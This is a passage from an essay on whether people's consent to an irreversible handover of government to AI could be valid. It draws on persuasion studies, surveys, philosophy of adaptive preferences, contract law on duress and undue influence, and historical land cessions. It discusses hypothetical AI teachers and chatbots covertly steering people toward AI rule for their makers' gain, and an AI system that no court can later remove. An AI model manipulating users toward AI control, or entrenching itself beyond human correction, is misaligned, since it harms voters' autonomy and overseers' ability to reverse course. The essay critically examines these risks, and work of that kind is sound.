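With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4. Each time a piece of evidence goes round the loop, it comes back counting four times as much. People keep making new observations, but these add up too slowly to outweigh the early evidence, so the group grows ever more certain of whatever that evidence happened to suggest. The proof shows that the group's answer will be wrong, though perhaps only slightly. It also assumes that people never realise they are hearing their own views again. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a source less when it speaks for millions than when it speaks for a few friends.

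They then had a small OpenAI model play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority about four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young. On every topic, the group's views converged near one extreme. But the same model played everyone, including the authority, so real people might agree much less readily.

Finally, Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what people wrote in 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT. Over a year this variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. It took a downward turn when a new version of either model arrived, as the hypothesis predicts, though the researchers say they aren't certain why. Among the most active users, all six estimates pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant. The messages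 also show only what people raised with a chatbot, and people may hold moral or religious views that they never mention to it.

### What young people think of AI

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 86% had used AI and 24% used it daily. Of those who had used it, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of this group sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. Twelve percent of all the children, and 27% of daily users, would ask a chatbot before an adult if they had a question about their health or body. Only 35% knew that AI can't tell true statements from false ones.

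AI companions are also common, but they do not seem to have replaced friends. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people worldwide, in which 33% had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Children are not especially fond of AI, either. In another American survey, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), only 11% of teenagers who had used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot". When asked which platform they couldn't live without, 4% of the young people chose ChatGPT.

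One poll suggests that many young adults would accept rule by AI. In Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), 41% of 1,496 likely American voters under 40 said that if AI continues to improve, they would support taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an AI system control most public policy, while 49% said they would oppose it. But the question began by saying that many Americans are unhappy with their officials, and the pollsters worked with a campaigning website, StoppingSocialism.com. They also surveyed nobody over 40, so the poll can't show that the young differ from the old.

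A Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, two-thirds of them under 35, points the other way. Only 3.7% said their first choice was for an AI to make their community's decisions. 65.8% said AI should never set the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than people. The participants were internet users and not a representative sample. In earlier rounds, described in the project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 58% trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, though this may reflect distrust of the representatives more than trust in chatbots.

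Familiarity with AI has not made young Americans more enthusiastic about it. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up 24 points since 2021. That share is higher than among people aged 30 to 64 and slightly lower than among people over 65.

None of these respondents grew up as the granddaughter did. A child born in the month of ChatGPT's release turned four in November 2026 and won't be able to vote until 2040. To learn whether an AI upbringing changes political values, researchers would have to follow children for many years, ideally in places where a lottery decided which schools got AI teachers. The granddaughter is still a thought experiment, and the evidence shows only that some of the influences in her story are real.

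### Wanting what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable as his model of *adaptive preferences*, which people form by unconsciously adjusting their wants to the options they have. Elster distinguished this from learning. A villager who moves to the city, comes to prefer it, and still prefers it after moving back has learned something about the two places. If she prefers whichever place she is living in, her preferences are adaptive.

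Elster also thought that a want cannot be the product of necessity if the person is free to act otherwise. The granddaughter is free to vote for human government, so her preference for AI government doesn't seem to be a product of necessity. But after sixty years of delegation, human ministers may have had little practice at making decisions. She may then be right to prefer an AI system, as the fox would be right not to want grapes that had rotted on the vine. Elster's account fits her children better, because they won't be able to have human government at all and may conclude that it was never worth having.

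Serene Khader objected to the idea that people with adaptive preferences can't choose for themselves. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she discussed women in poor households who eat less so that the men and boys can eat more. On her account, a person's preference is suspect if it is inconsistent with her basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and she would probably give it up after thinking it over in better ones. The granddaughter is healthy and educated and has plenty of friends, so her preference would be suspect on this account only if having a say in government is part of basic flourishing. Supporters and opponents of a handover disagree about whether it is.

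In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), Donald Bruckner argued that many of these preferences are rational. A violinist who loses two fingers and comes to love conducting isn't fooling herself. In Bruckner's view, she differs from the fox because she endorses her new preference when she reflects on it. The granddaughter also endorses hers, so his defense seems to cover her too.

That seems right as an answer to Bruckner's question, which was what the granddaughter has reason to do. It doesn't settle what other people may do because of her preference. If a rival had crushed the violinist's hand, her love of conducting would be a good reason for her to conduct, but it wouldn't be a defence for the rival.

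### How the preference came about

John Christman proposed a test of autonomy based on a desire's history in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Under this test, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. The test also requires that nothing prevented her from reflecting and that she is not deceiving herself.

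Imagine that the granddaughter gets to read every instruction that the makers of her AI teacher ever gave it. In one version of the story, they told it to teach children well, and she came to trust AI because it did. She would probably shrug. In another, they told it to speak warmly of AI government to children under ten, because children who hear this early are more likely to vote yes. She might well feel that somebody had used her. She holds the same view with the same sincerity in both versions, so asking her about the view alone would not reveal the difference. (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment with visible instructions suggests that people do react in this way.)

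The weakness of Christman's test is that upbringing also affects what people resist, so the test works best on people whose upbringing left them able to object to it. If the teacher had taught the granddaughter that suspicion of AI is an ugly prejudice, she might read the second set of instructions and find them admirable. Christman could reply that such teaching stops her from reflecting properly. But most parents teach their children that some views, such as that cannibalism is acceptable, are not worth considering, and few people think this deprives the children of their autonomy.

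### Being glad afterwards

Elizabeth Harman argued in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009) that expecting to be glad of a choice doesn't always justify making it. Her argument applies to advocates of a handover who might say that the method doesn't matter as long as later generations are glad of the result. In one of her examples, the parents of a deaf baby could have the deafness cured. They expect that if they don't, their child will grow up to love his life, and they will all be glad they left him as he was. They may be right, but Harman thinks they should still cure him. People reasonably become attached to the lives and the people they actually have, even if another choice would have been better.

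A man whose grandparents met in a refugee camp can be glad they met without thinking that the war that drove them there was justified. After a handover, almost everyone would eventually owe their existence to it, because without it different people would have met and had different children. They could reasonably be glad of that, but their gladness wouldn't settle whether the handover was right.

Approval is even weaker evidence if the handover itself produces it. A hypnotist who empties a patient's bank account could also suggest to her that she will be delighted about it. Her delight is no evidence that he treated her well, because she would have felt it whatever he had done with the money. When a child screams at the dentist and is grateful ten years later, the gratitude is better evidence, because it probably would not have come if the dentist had pulled out a healthy tooth.

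Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that before hearing from later generations, we think a handover is equally likely to have gone well or badly. If it went well, there is a 90% chance that they will approve of it. If it went badly, the chance is 30%. Their approval then raises the probability that it went well from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. But if the system runs the schools and makes the news, they might have an 85% chance of approving even of a bad handover. Their approval then raises the probability only to 51%. (Contract law has a related rule about when a wronged party can affirm a voidable contract.)

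### The objection from ordinary moral change

Every generation is shaped by the one before, and most have dropped values their ancestors held dear. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Many of those who approved in 2021 had grandparents who would have been horrified, but few people think those grandparents should have had a veto.

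This defeats any argument that a handover would be wrong just because earlier people would have refused it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture shapes what people want, and note that many past societies would have found the modern Western attachment to individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. They answer that we can still ask which cultures are good for people. But a culture might be good for people who never agreed to it, so answering that question wouldn't settle whether the granddaughter's consent is valid.

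The principle behind the objection also limits what the granddaughter's generation may do. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not ruin it for the next. He concluded that a constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the dead have no right to rule. If the grandmother may not bind the granddaughter, then the granddaughter may not bind her own grandchildren by accepting a handover that no human office can undo.

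Generations make other permanent choices, such as driving a species to extinction. These leave later people with fewer options, but a handover would take away their power to choose among those that remain.

The grandmother should also be heard as a witness, even without a veto. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. The grandmother knew human government but never saw a mature AI system at work, while the granddaughter knows AI well but may never have seen capable people govern without it. The generation between them comes closest to knowing both, so its opinion is worth more than either of theirs. A country that waits sixty years between referendums will hear very little of that opinion.

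### Telling legitimate change from manufactured change

If values may change, we need a way to distinguish a genuine change of mind from the effect of a successful persuasion campaign. An obvious test is whether people could hear rival views. Attitudes to marriage between Black and white Americans changed during decades of open argument, which included couples who had suffered under the old laws. Some communities give children much less exposure to other views. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents in Wisconsin take their children out of school after the eighth grade, which the parents wanted partly to keep them from worldly influences. Joel Feinberg responded in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that parents hold some of a child's future choices in trust and may not close them off before the child is old enough to make them.

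Openness is easy to fake, though. The granddaughter's AI teacher could have put every argument against a handover on the reading list and taught each one with a little less enthusiasm. It helps if children also hear those arguments from people who believe them.

It also matters who shapes a generation's views, and why. In the 1920s, American electricity companies examined school textbooks and pressed publishers to change passages that favoured public ownership of power. Pupils who came to like private power companies as a result were sincere, but the companies had shaped their views for their own benefit. A firm that makes AI teachers and would gain from a handover would be in the same position.

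State schools teach children to respect the state, so self-interest alone can't be enough to condemn an influence. But these schools compete with parents, churches and newspapers, and voters can replace the government that runs them. AI could weaken that competition. Yakura and colleagues point out that a great many people now talk to a handful of AI systems, which is closer to early broadcasting than to the internet. In their simulation, one committed source at the centre of such a network also changed the vocabulary of people who never talked to it.

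Trust in AI government may spread without anyone controlling it. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile persona that became famous as Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues describe how stories about Sydney then entered the training data of later models, so that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems. Nobody planned this. If trust in AI government spread in the same way, there would be no culprit to find, and it would be more useful to ask whether people could notice the change and correct it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could speed up cultural change so much that people have no time to do so.

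That makes the ability to reverse course the most useful of these tests. A federal investigation exposed the electricity companies' campaign, and in 1935 Congress passed a law to break up the largest of them. The test can be applied to a handover even though a transfer of final power is by definition irreversible, because it concerns the change in values, which comes before the vote. The granddaughter's country could let an AI system govern for some years under a parliament that can overrule it, return to human government for long enough to get good at it again, and only then hold the referendum. If people still preferred the AI system, they would resemble Elster's villager who has moved back to the village and still prefers the city, but their great-grandchildren, born after the handover, would have lived only under the AI system.

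## Duress, undue influence and unconscionability as tests

People who sign a contract, like people who vote yes, appear to agree, and judges have spent centuries working out when that appearance is false. Suppose a farmer signs away his house. A court may set the contract aside for *duress* if the other party threatened him, or for *undue influence* if someone wore him down or misused his trust. It may also refuse to enforce the contract as *unconscionable*, usually because the terms heavily favor the other party and the farmer was in no position to bargain.

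The details vary between countries. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) is a good summary of American law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, compiled it from decided cases. American courts often follow it, although it is not a statute.

### Duress

Under section 175 of the Restatement, a victim may set a contract aside if the other party's improper threat induced her to agree and left her no reasonable alternative. In an example from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016), a supplier threatens to hold up essential goods unless the buyer pays more than the agreed price. This is not duress if the buyer can get identical goods elsewhere. An unusually timid victim can still claim duress, as long as the threat is what made her agree.

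Under Section 176, it is always improper to threaten a crime, a criminal prosecution or a bad-faith lawsuit, or to make a threat that breaches the duty of good faith under an existing contract. Some other threats are improper only if the resulting exchange is unfair, such as threats that work mainly because of earlier unfair dealing or that use power for illegitimate ends.

If the power grid company in the imagined referendum owes two years' notice, its threat to stop service after a no vote is a threat to break its contract, which is hardly good faith. Voters with no other source of electricity have no reasonable alternative. If the vote were a contract, these voters could probably set it aside.

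The case is harder if the company's contract has expired and it may lawfully leave. An American court might still find a threat to leave improper, but only if it also found the exchange unfair. English judges have applied a stricter test for duress.

### Lawful threats in English law

English courts began to recognise *economic duress*, in which the pressure falls on someone's business or livelihood, in the 1970s. Such pressure can be applied by manipulating supply, demand or contract terms (Kiener, 2026). The victim must show that the pressure was illegitimate, that it was a significant cause of the agreement, and that they had no reasonable alternative.

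The leading case on lawful threats is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel, a travel agent in Birmingham, earned almost all its income from selling the airline's tickets, and no other airline flew directly between Britain and Pakistan. Several agents claimed that the airline owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline gave notice that it would end Times Travel's contract, and three days later it cut the firm's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60. The contract allowed it to do both. The airline then offered a new contract, on condition that Times Travel gave up its claims to past commission. Times Travel signed because it would otherwise soon have gone out of business.

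A judge later found that the airline had owed the largest part of the commission, worth about £1.2 million. The Supreme Court still upheld the new contract. All five judges accepted that a threat to do something lawful can amount to duress, as it can in blackmail. But Lord Hodge, writing for the majority, found only two situations in which English courts had set contracts aside on this ground.

In one kind of case, somebody exploits knowledge of a crime. In 1866, for example, the House of Lords released a father from an agreement to take on his son's debts, which he had made because a bank hinted that it would otherwise prosecute the son for forgery. In the other, somebody who has already wronged the victim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre them into dropping their claim. A shipowner did this after breaking a contract to carry scrap metal to China. He promised the customer another ship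 and full compensation, waited until it was too late to find a ship elsewhere, and then refused to provide one unless the customer waived its claims.

Lord Burrows would have gone further and let the agent win if the airline had known that it owed the money and had deliberately made the agent more vulnerable. He agreed with the result because the airline had believed that it owed nothing. The majority thought that even a demand in bad faith would not be enough, because a monopolist may use its bargaining power as fully as it likes.

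A grid company whose contract has run out is in much the same position as the airline, so by the majority's reasoning it could make a yes vote a condition of staying. It would be more like the shipowner if it had promised to train its replacements, failed to, assured the government that it would stay anyway, and then demanded the vote a week before winter.

The majority kept the rule narrow partly because firms make contracts under pressure every day and need to know those contracts will hold. This is a good reason in commerce, but it hardly applies to a handover, which a country makes once. Anyone who uses the English test to judge a handover could keep its three elements but treat many more kinds of pressure as illegitimate.

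Even on a broad view, duress requires someone to make a threat. Voters who automate their defences because a neighbouring state has done so can't plead duress if that state has threatened nobody.

### Pressure without a wrongful threat

In June 1964 the police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a primary school teacher in California, for homosexual activity, which was then a crime. By his account, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the superintendent and the school's principal came to his flat. They said that they wanted to help him, that there was no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise his arrest if he didn't resign at once. He signed a resignation, but the charges collapsed the next month and he asked for his job back.

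The California Courts of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966) rejected his claim of duress, because the district had a right, and even a duty, to begin dismissal proceedings. But the judges held that, if his account was true, he could set the resignation aside for undue influence. They described this as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It combines a person who is unusually easy to pressure with another who applies too much pressure. They listed seven common signs of what they called "overpersuasion":

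- The discussion takes place at an unusual time.
- The parties complete the deal in an unusual place.
- The persuader insists on finishing at once.
- The persuader puts extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay.
- Several people work on one person.
- That person has no adviser.
- The persuaders say that there is no time to consult one.

No single sign is decisive, but several together suggest excessive pressure. The judges thought Odorizzi would have had little to complain about if the superintendent had called him into the office a day or two later, explained his options and let him think overnight.

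A referendum after a long campaign would show few of these signs, but a government could produce most of them by calling a vote during a blackout and insisting that a rival state will win unless the country decides by Friday. People who argue that a country must automate before its rivals do stress the consequences of delay. They may be right about them, but a real emergency also makes voters easier to pressure.

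*Odorizzi* fits AI persuasion less well. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems changed people's minds by giving them a great many claims, so they seem to have convinced people's judgment rather than bypassed it. The Californian judges accepted that an ordinary person who faces extraordinary force is as badly matched as a weak person who faces ordinary force, and a lawyer could use that passage against a chatbot that out-argues world champion debaters. But the judges also said that a woman who buys a dress on impulse must keep it, even if the saleswoman used all her wiles. A voter who talks to a chatbot for 14 minutes and then has a month to think is more like the dress buyer than like Odorizzi.

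### Trusted advisers

Section 177 of the Restatement also covers unfair persuasion by someone whom the victim justifiably trusts to look after her welfare. English judges have worked out in more detail how to prove this kind of undue influence. Their fullest account is in the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which combined eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for the debts of their husbands or their husbands' companies. The wives later said their husbands had pressured or misled them.

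Lord Nicholls explained that a person can establish undue influence without evidence of any particular act of pressure. She has to show that she trusted the other party with her affairs, or was otherwise under that party's influence, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. A court will then infer that the other party misused the influence unless that party can show otherwise. Courts presume the influence itself in some relationships, such as parent and child or doctor and patient. The transaction must still call for an explanation, so a doctor would have to explain why a patient gave him her house, but not why she gave him a Christmas present. He needs a stronger explanation the more the transaction disadvantages her.

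Suppose a voter has relied on a chatbot for years for advice about her money and health. She asks it how to vote, and it recommends giving final authority to a system from the same company. She trusts the chatbot, its maker would gain, and the transfer is enormous. By analogy, the company would have to show that she decided freely, and she wouldn't have to identify a particular statement that misled her. That would help her a great deal if the influence was a slight slant spread over thousands of conversations.

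The desire for good government explains why a voter might let an AI system govern, but not why she would agree never to be able to replace it. Her vote therefore needs further explanation, though an advocate of a handover would say that this natural desire is enough.

The rule might help the granddaughter who grew up with an AI teacher, but it would not help someone who consulted a chatbot once and hardly trusted it. In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), a father who had run out of money got his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance for his debts. The children won because none of them was fully free of his control and he offered no defence, even though nobody could prove that he had pressed them. If the granddaughter had voted at eighteen for the company that made her teacher, her position would have been similar to theirs. At thirty she would normally count as independent,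 unless the same company still supplied her companion and her news.

### Independent advice

In *Etridge*, any undue influence came from the husbands, but the banks stood to gain from it. A bank could lose its security even if it had done nothing wrong, because it knew that wives in this situation were at risk. To protect itself, it had to make sure the wife understood what she was doing, usually by getting confirmation that a solicitor had advised her.

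Lord Nicholls set out the minimum this advice should cover. The solicitor has to explain what the documents mean in practice, including that the wife could lose her home and go bankrupt. He must tell her how large the risks are and that the decision is hers alone, and ask whether she wants to go ahead or would rather negotiate. He must meet her in person, without the husband, and the bank must supply the financial information he needs. The solicitor cannot normally veto the deal, since adults may make unwise decisions.

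The principle also applies outside marriage. Courts had already applied it to a junior employee who gave an unlimited guarantee of her employer's debts, secured on her flat. By analogy, if one company's chatbot persuaded voters in a referendum to give power to another company's system, the second company could not defend the result just by pointing out that it had persuaded nobody. It would need to have made sure that voters got proper advice.

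Two features of *Etridge* make it a weak model for a handover. To keep costs down, the judges let the wife's solicitor act for her husband as well, provided there was no conflict of interest. Voters would need advisers who gain nothing from the result, and these may be hard to find if most people get their advice from a few AI companies. Lord Nicholls also warned that someone may fully understand a transaction and still act under another person's influence. A voter could pass an exam on the system's powers and still vote yes only because of her chatbot's influence.

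### Weak bargainers and bad terms

Under section 208 of the Restatement, if a contract or one of its terms was unconscionable when the contract was made, a court may refuse to enforce the contract or may strike out the term. The section doesn't define "unconscionable". Judges often use the description from *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), a federal appeal in Washington, DC, which described unconscionability as a lack of meaningful choice for one party together with terms that unreasonably favour the other.

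Ora Lee Williams had been buying household goods from the store in instalments since 1957. A clause in the small print spread each payment over everything she had bought, so she owned none of it until she had paid for all of it. In 1962, when she owed only $164, the store sold her a $515 stereo. The store knew she was supporting seven children on $218 a month from the government. When she fell behind, it tried to take everything back. The appeal judges sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the terms were unconscionable.

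Her purchases resemble a series of delegations, since each one put everything she had bought before at risk. The judges could deal with the whole series because a single clause linked all the purchases. If a country makes twenty separate delegations, each on fair terms, there is no such clause to strike out, even if together they leave people with no control.

The Supreme Court of Canada took a broad view of unconscionability in *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020). David Heller earned about C$400 to C$600 a week before expenses delivering food through Uber's app. To use the app, he had to agree to take any dispute to mediation and arbitration under Dutch law. Starting that process would cost him US$14,500, well over half his yearly earnings. The majority struck out the arbitration clause because bargaining power was unequal and the bargain was improvident, meaning that it unduly favoured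 the stronger party or disadvantaged the weaker one. Heller did not have to prove that Uber had known about his weakness or meant to exploit it.

English law is narrower here too. A person must have been at a serious disadvantage, perhaps through poverty, ignorance or lack of advice, and the other party must have exploited this in a morally culpable way to get oppressive terms. Rescue at sea is an exception of sorts. In a 1903 case, a tug's master demanded £1,000 to help a ship in danger, and the court cut his fee to £200. The mechanic who finds a driver stuck in a snowstorm may likewise charge for the tow, but perhaps only up to a limit.

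Voters without wages who trade political control for a guaranteed income are in a very weak bargaining position. Under the Canadian test, this inequality counts even if the companies offering the income did not cause it and threatened nobody, so the test covers cases that duress does not.

The voters would also have to show that the bargain was bad. If the income is twice what most of them ever earned, the bargain may look very good, and judges have no practice in valuing political control. A better argument comes from *Heller*, where the arbitration clause was improvident because it left Heller with rights that he couldn't afford to enforce. Voters who give up the courts would also be left with rights they couldn't enforce, however generous the income was.

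### A general rule against unequal bargaining power

In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1975), Lord Denning argued that duress, undue influence and unconscionable bargains were all examples of one principle, that courts should help people who, because their bargaining power is badly impaired, make very unfair contracts without independent advice. Herbert Bundy, an elderly farmer, had mortgaged his farmhouse, his only real asset, to support his son's failing business. The bank's assistant manager brought the papers to the farmhouse, and Bundy, who had trusted the bank for years, signed them without independent advice. The Court of Appeal set the mortgage aside, but the other two judges relied on undue influence rather than Lord Denning's broader principle.

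The House of Lords disapproved of this principle in *National Westminster Bank v Morgan* (1985). Lord Scarman doubted that the law needed it, because Parliament had already passed statutes to protect weaker parties. In *Times Travel*, Lord Hodge repeated that English law has no such doctrine and that regulating unequal bargaining power is a job for Parliament.

Lord Denning's principle would fit the case of the voters with no wages, but, like the Canadian test, it applies only when the terms are unfair. If judges removed that requirement, most employment contracts and many ordinary purchases would be open to challenge. Lord Scarman's reason for caution is sound as long as Parliament can step in, but it is much weaker when the bargain would end Parliament's power to do so.

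### The tests applied to the referendum

The table treats the referendum as if it were a contract and compares a version that each doctrine catches with one that it misses.

| Doctrine | What the voters would have to show | A vote it catches | A vote it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duress | An improper threat that caused them to agree and left no reasonable alternative | The grid company will break its contract unless people vote yes | A neighbouring state has automated its defences but threatened nobody |
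| Undue influence by pressure | Unusual susceptibility and excessive pressure | The government calls a snap vote during a blackout and says there is no time for advice | Chatbots convince people by argument during a long campaign |
| Undue influence through trust | Trust or dependence, and a transaction that calls for an explanation | People follow a personal chatbot whose maker gains from a yes | People who distrust AI vote yes because they think a handover is inevitable |
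| Unconscionability | Very unequal bargaining power and very unfair terms (in England, also culpable exploitation) | People without wages trade away the courts for an income that they then can't enforce | Parliament makes twenty small delegations, each on fair terms |

Undue influence through trust seems the best fit for AI advisers, because it doesn't require a threat, a lie or proof of what the adviser said. But it covers only advisers people rely on, and none of the doctrines helps much when people wrongly believe a handover is inevitable and nobody set out to make them believe it. If the company spread the belief with false statements of fact, voters could use the separate law of misrepresentation. But the false statement has to come from the other party or its agent, as the New Law Journal explains, and an honest forecast that turns out wrong usually isn't enough.

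### Undue influence by machines

Judges developed these rules for people, and legal scholars have begun to ask how they apply to AI. In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) point out that courts generally apply undue influence to dealings between humans, while AI systems pursue purposes that humans have set. If a chatbot has no motives of its own, it is unclear who has misused the user's trust.

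In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks argues that an AI system can create a relationship of trust through what it says and how it presents itself. In his view, whether it has done so depends on how the deployer (the company that puts the system in front of users) designs and markets it, and on how people actually use it. Marks would then hold the deployer to duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, which it could not escape in its terms of service. He thinks courts could apply these duties now, without new legislation.

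His duty of loyalty would rule out self-dealing and exploiting emotional reliance. A company that sells a chatbot as a trusted adviser would probably breach it if the chatbot urged users to put the company's system in charge of the country. The duty would be weaker, or absent, if users treated the chatbot as an authority when it had never claimed to be one, as many people might with a general-purpose assistant.

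Lee argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that developers keep a persistent and partly hidden influence over AI agents that are supposed to act for the user, and that agency law is not equipped to deal with it. This influence is also a problem for the rules on independent advice, since a voter may think that an agent works only for her.

Keren's *The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence* (2023) would extend undue influence to all contractual manipulation, including digital techniques that exploit weaknesses everyone has. This would cover much AI persuasion of people who are neither exhausted nor dependent. But if everyone counts as vulnerable, judges need another way to separate manipulation from ordinary salesmanship. Tjong Tjin Tai's *Contract Law and Persuasive Design* finds hardly any theory about where that boundary lies. Faraoni's *AI-enabled manipulative techniques* asks whether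 a contract signed because of AI manipulation would be valid in England, where the European Union's ban on such manipulation doesn't apply.

Recent lawsuits over chatbot conversations have relied on other areas of law. According to Yahoudai and Washington-Rothbaum (2026), in *When AI causes harm*, people who say chatbots worsened mental health crises have sued for negligence and defective products. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) describes a case closer to contract law. The insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT led a woman to breach a settlement by encouraging her to reopen her lawsuit, and it is suing OpenAI for interfering with the contract, among other things. Undue influence would protect the person who took the advice, whereas Nippon Life is suing over its own losses.

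### Setting an agreement aside

If someone seizes a woman's hand and forces it to sign a contract, the document is void, meaning there is no contract. LibreTexts' *Duress and Undue Influence* explains that a threat normally makes a contract only *voidable*, so it binds her until she chooses to set it aside. Undue influence has the same effect.

Someone pressured into a contract can lose the right to cancel it by affirming it or by waiting too long. In 1973 a Korean shipyard demanded an extra 10% for a tanker it was building, to which it had no right. The buyer had already arranged to hire the ship out, so it paid under protest. An English judge later found that this was economic duress, but the buyer lost because it had made its final payments without further protest and waited eight months after delivery before asking for the money back.

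The claim in *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), which Allen (2022) describes as the leading English case on religious undue influence, also failed. Miss Allcard had given almost everything she owned to a closed religious sisterhood whose rules forbade members to seek outside advice without permission. She left in 1879 but didn't ask for the money back until 1885. CAUL OER Collective's *Undue influence* reproduces a passage in which one of the judges noted that her solicitor had told her in 1880 that the sum was too large to leave behind. She chose not to pursue it then, so the court refused to help her.

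Those six years counted against her because she had left the sisterhood. Lord Diplock explained in a 1982 case that a victim can affirm a contract only after the pressure has stopped affecting her mind. If Miss Allcard had stayed under the sisterhood's influence, her silence would have proved very little.

People could not leave after a handover. If the system that gained from the vote also taught their children and supplied their news, its influence would not have ended, so under Lord Diplock's rule neither fifty years of silence nor 95% approval in the polls would affirm the original agreement. People would still have the right to set the agreement aside, but no way to use it.

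Courts also generally refuse to unwind a contract if they can't put the parties roughly back where they started, though they can sometimes order a payment instead. A country whose people no longer know how to govern it can't be returned to its old position, and a payment would do little to make up for losing control of the treasury.

The law usually treats an agreement as binding until someone challenges it, which makes sense when a court can undo the damage. A handover based on a defective agreement would be permanent. It would therefore be safer to require the handover's supporters to show that the agreement is sound before anyone acts on it, much as banks must now arrange advice before a wife guarantees her husband's debts.

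Surgeons amputate legs every day without waiting until every doubt is gone, but they must get proper consent before they operate, because a right to change her mind afterwards would be no use to the patient. Supporters of a handover could object that nothing permanent would ever happen if it had to wait for certainty, and that delay can also do harm, but requiring proper consent first does not demand certainty.

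### Where the contract analogy stops

These doctrines were made for contracts, and a handover is a constitutional change. If Bundy's signature is invalid, a court can cancel his mortgage without affecting anyone else's, but it can't release one deceived voter from a handover and leave the others bound. The 30% who voted no also have a complaint that these doctrines don't cover, because they never even appeared to agree. Free agreement isn't always enough even between two people, since no court would enforce a contract in which someone sold himself into slavery.

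Judges can still apply a similar idea to votes. In 2015 an English election court annulled the 2014 election of the mayor of Tower Hamlets, in London, for several kinds of misconduct, including undue spiritual influence. In a letter, 101 Muslim clerics had told voters that it was their religious duty to support him. The court was applying a statute on elections rather than contract law, but it also had to decide when people whom others trusted had gone too far in influencing them. Voters chose a new mayor in June 2015.

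AI systems are not legal parties either. Nobody can sue a chatbot or order it to give back what it received, so the law has to work through the people and companies behind it. That may be enough before a handover. Afterwards, the company may have no more power over the system than anyone else, so a judgment against the company would not return control of the army.

The most serious difference is that every case in this area depends on a court that both sides have to obey. Odorizzi could sue the school district because the district didn't run the courts. In the imagined referendum, voters give away the courts too. A judge could stop the transfer before it took effect, but afterwards she could hear a challenge only if the system let her.

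## Surrenders of political power in history and international law

A judge can examine whether a party signed an agreement freely only if the parties bring her the case. Historians can often examine a treaty in the same way many years later, because archives preserve what one side wrote in private. Several peoples have given up political power through agreements that seemed free at the time but seem less so when read alongside the letters, translations and ballot papers of the day.

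### Debts that ended in land sales

In *To Governor William H. Harrison Washington, February 27, 1803*, President Thomas Jefferson explained to the governor of the Indiana Territory how the United States would get land from Native Americans. Government trading houses would sell them goods at cost, which private traders couldn't match. Jefferson would be glad to see "the good and influential individuals among them run in debt", because people who owed more than they could pay became willing to give up land. He told Harrison to keep the letter secret, above all from the Native Americans.

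The trading houses were founded with better intentions. According to Jenkins (2023), in *Congress and the Rise and Fall of Indian Trading Houses, 1795-1822*, George Washington wanted them to protect Native Americans from dishonest traders and to draw them away from Britain and Spain, though he also hoped for more land sales.

In 1805 the Chickasaw leaders George Colbert and Chinnubbee told American officials that they had no land to sell. Chickasaw TV's *A deal struck with the federal government* recounts that the government's agent then brought up more than $20,000 that members of the nation owed to trading companies. That July the Chickasaw gave up 2.25 million acres, and the government paid off $20,000 of the debt, or less than a cent an acre. The price in the *Treaty with the Choctaw, 1805*, signed in November, was $50,500, of which $48,000 was to cover debts to traders and pay for livestock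 and other property that Choctaws had damaged or stolen. Three leading chiefs also each got $500 and a yearly payment for as long as they held office.

Jefferson's letter doesn't prove that his plan caused these sales. Private firms had been lending for years, and by 1795 one of them had a near monopoly of the trade in the Southeast (Encyclopedia of Alabama, *Panton, Leslie & Company*). Native Americans also used the trade for their own purposes. *Indian Factories and the American Empire of Commerce* (Nichols, 2016) describes hunters who used the government's trading houses to get rid of deerskins that private traders wouldn't buy.

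But the letter does show that the buyer welcomed the debts and hid the reason. A woman who knows a shop is giving her credit in the hope of getting her house will probably borrow less. Individuals owed the debts but the land belonged to the whole nation, so a Chickasaw who had never bought on credit lost his hunting grounds too.

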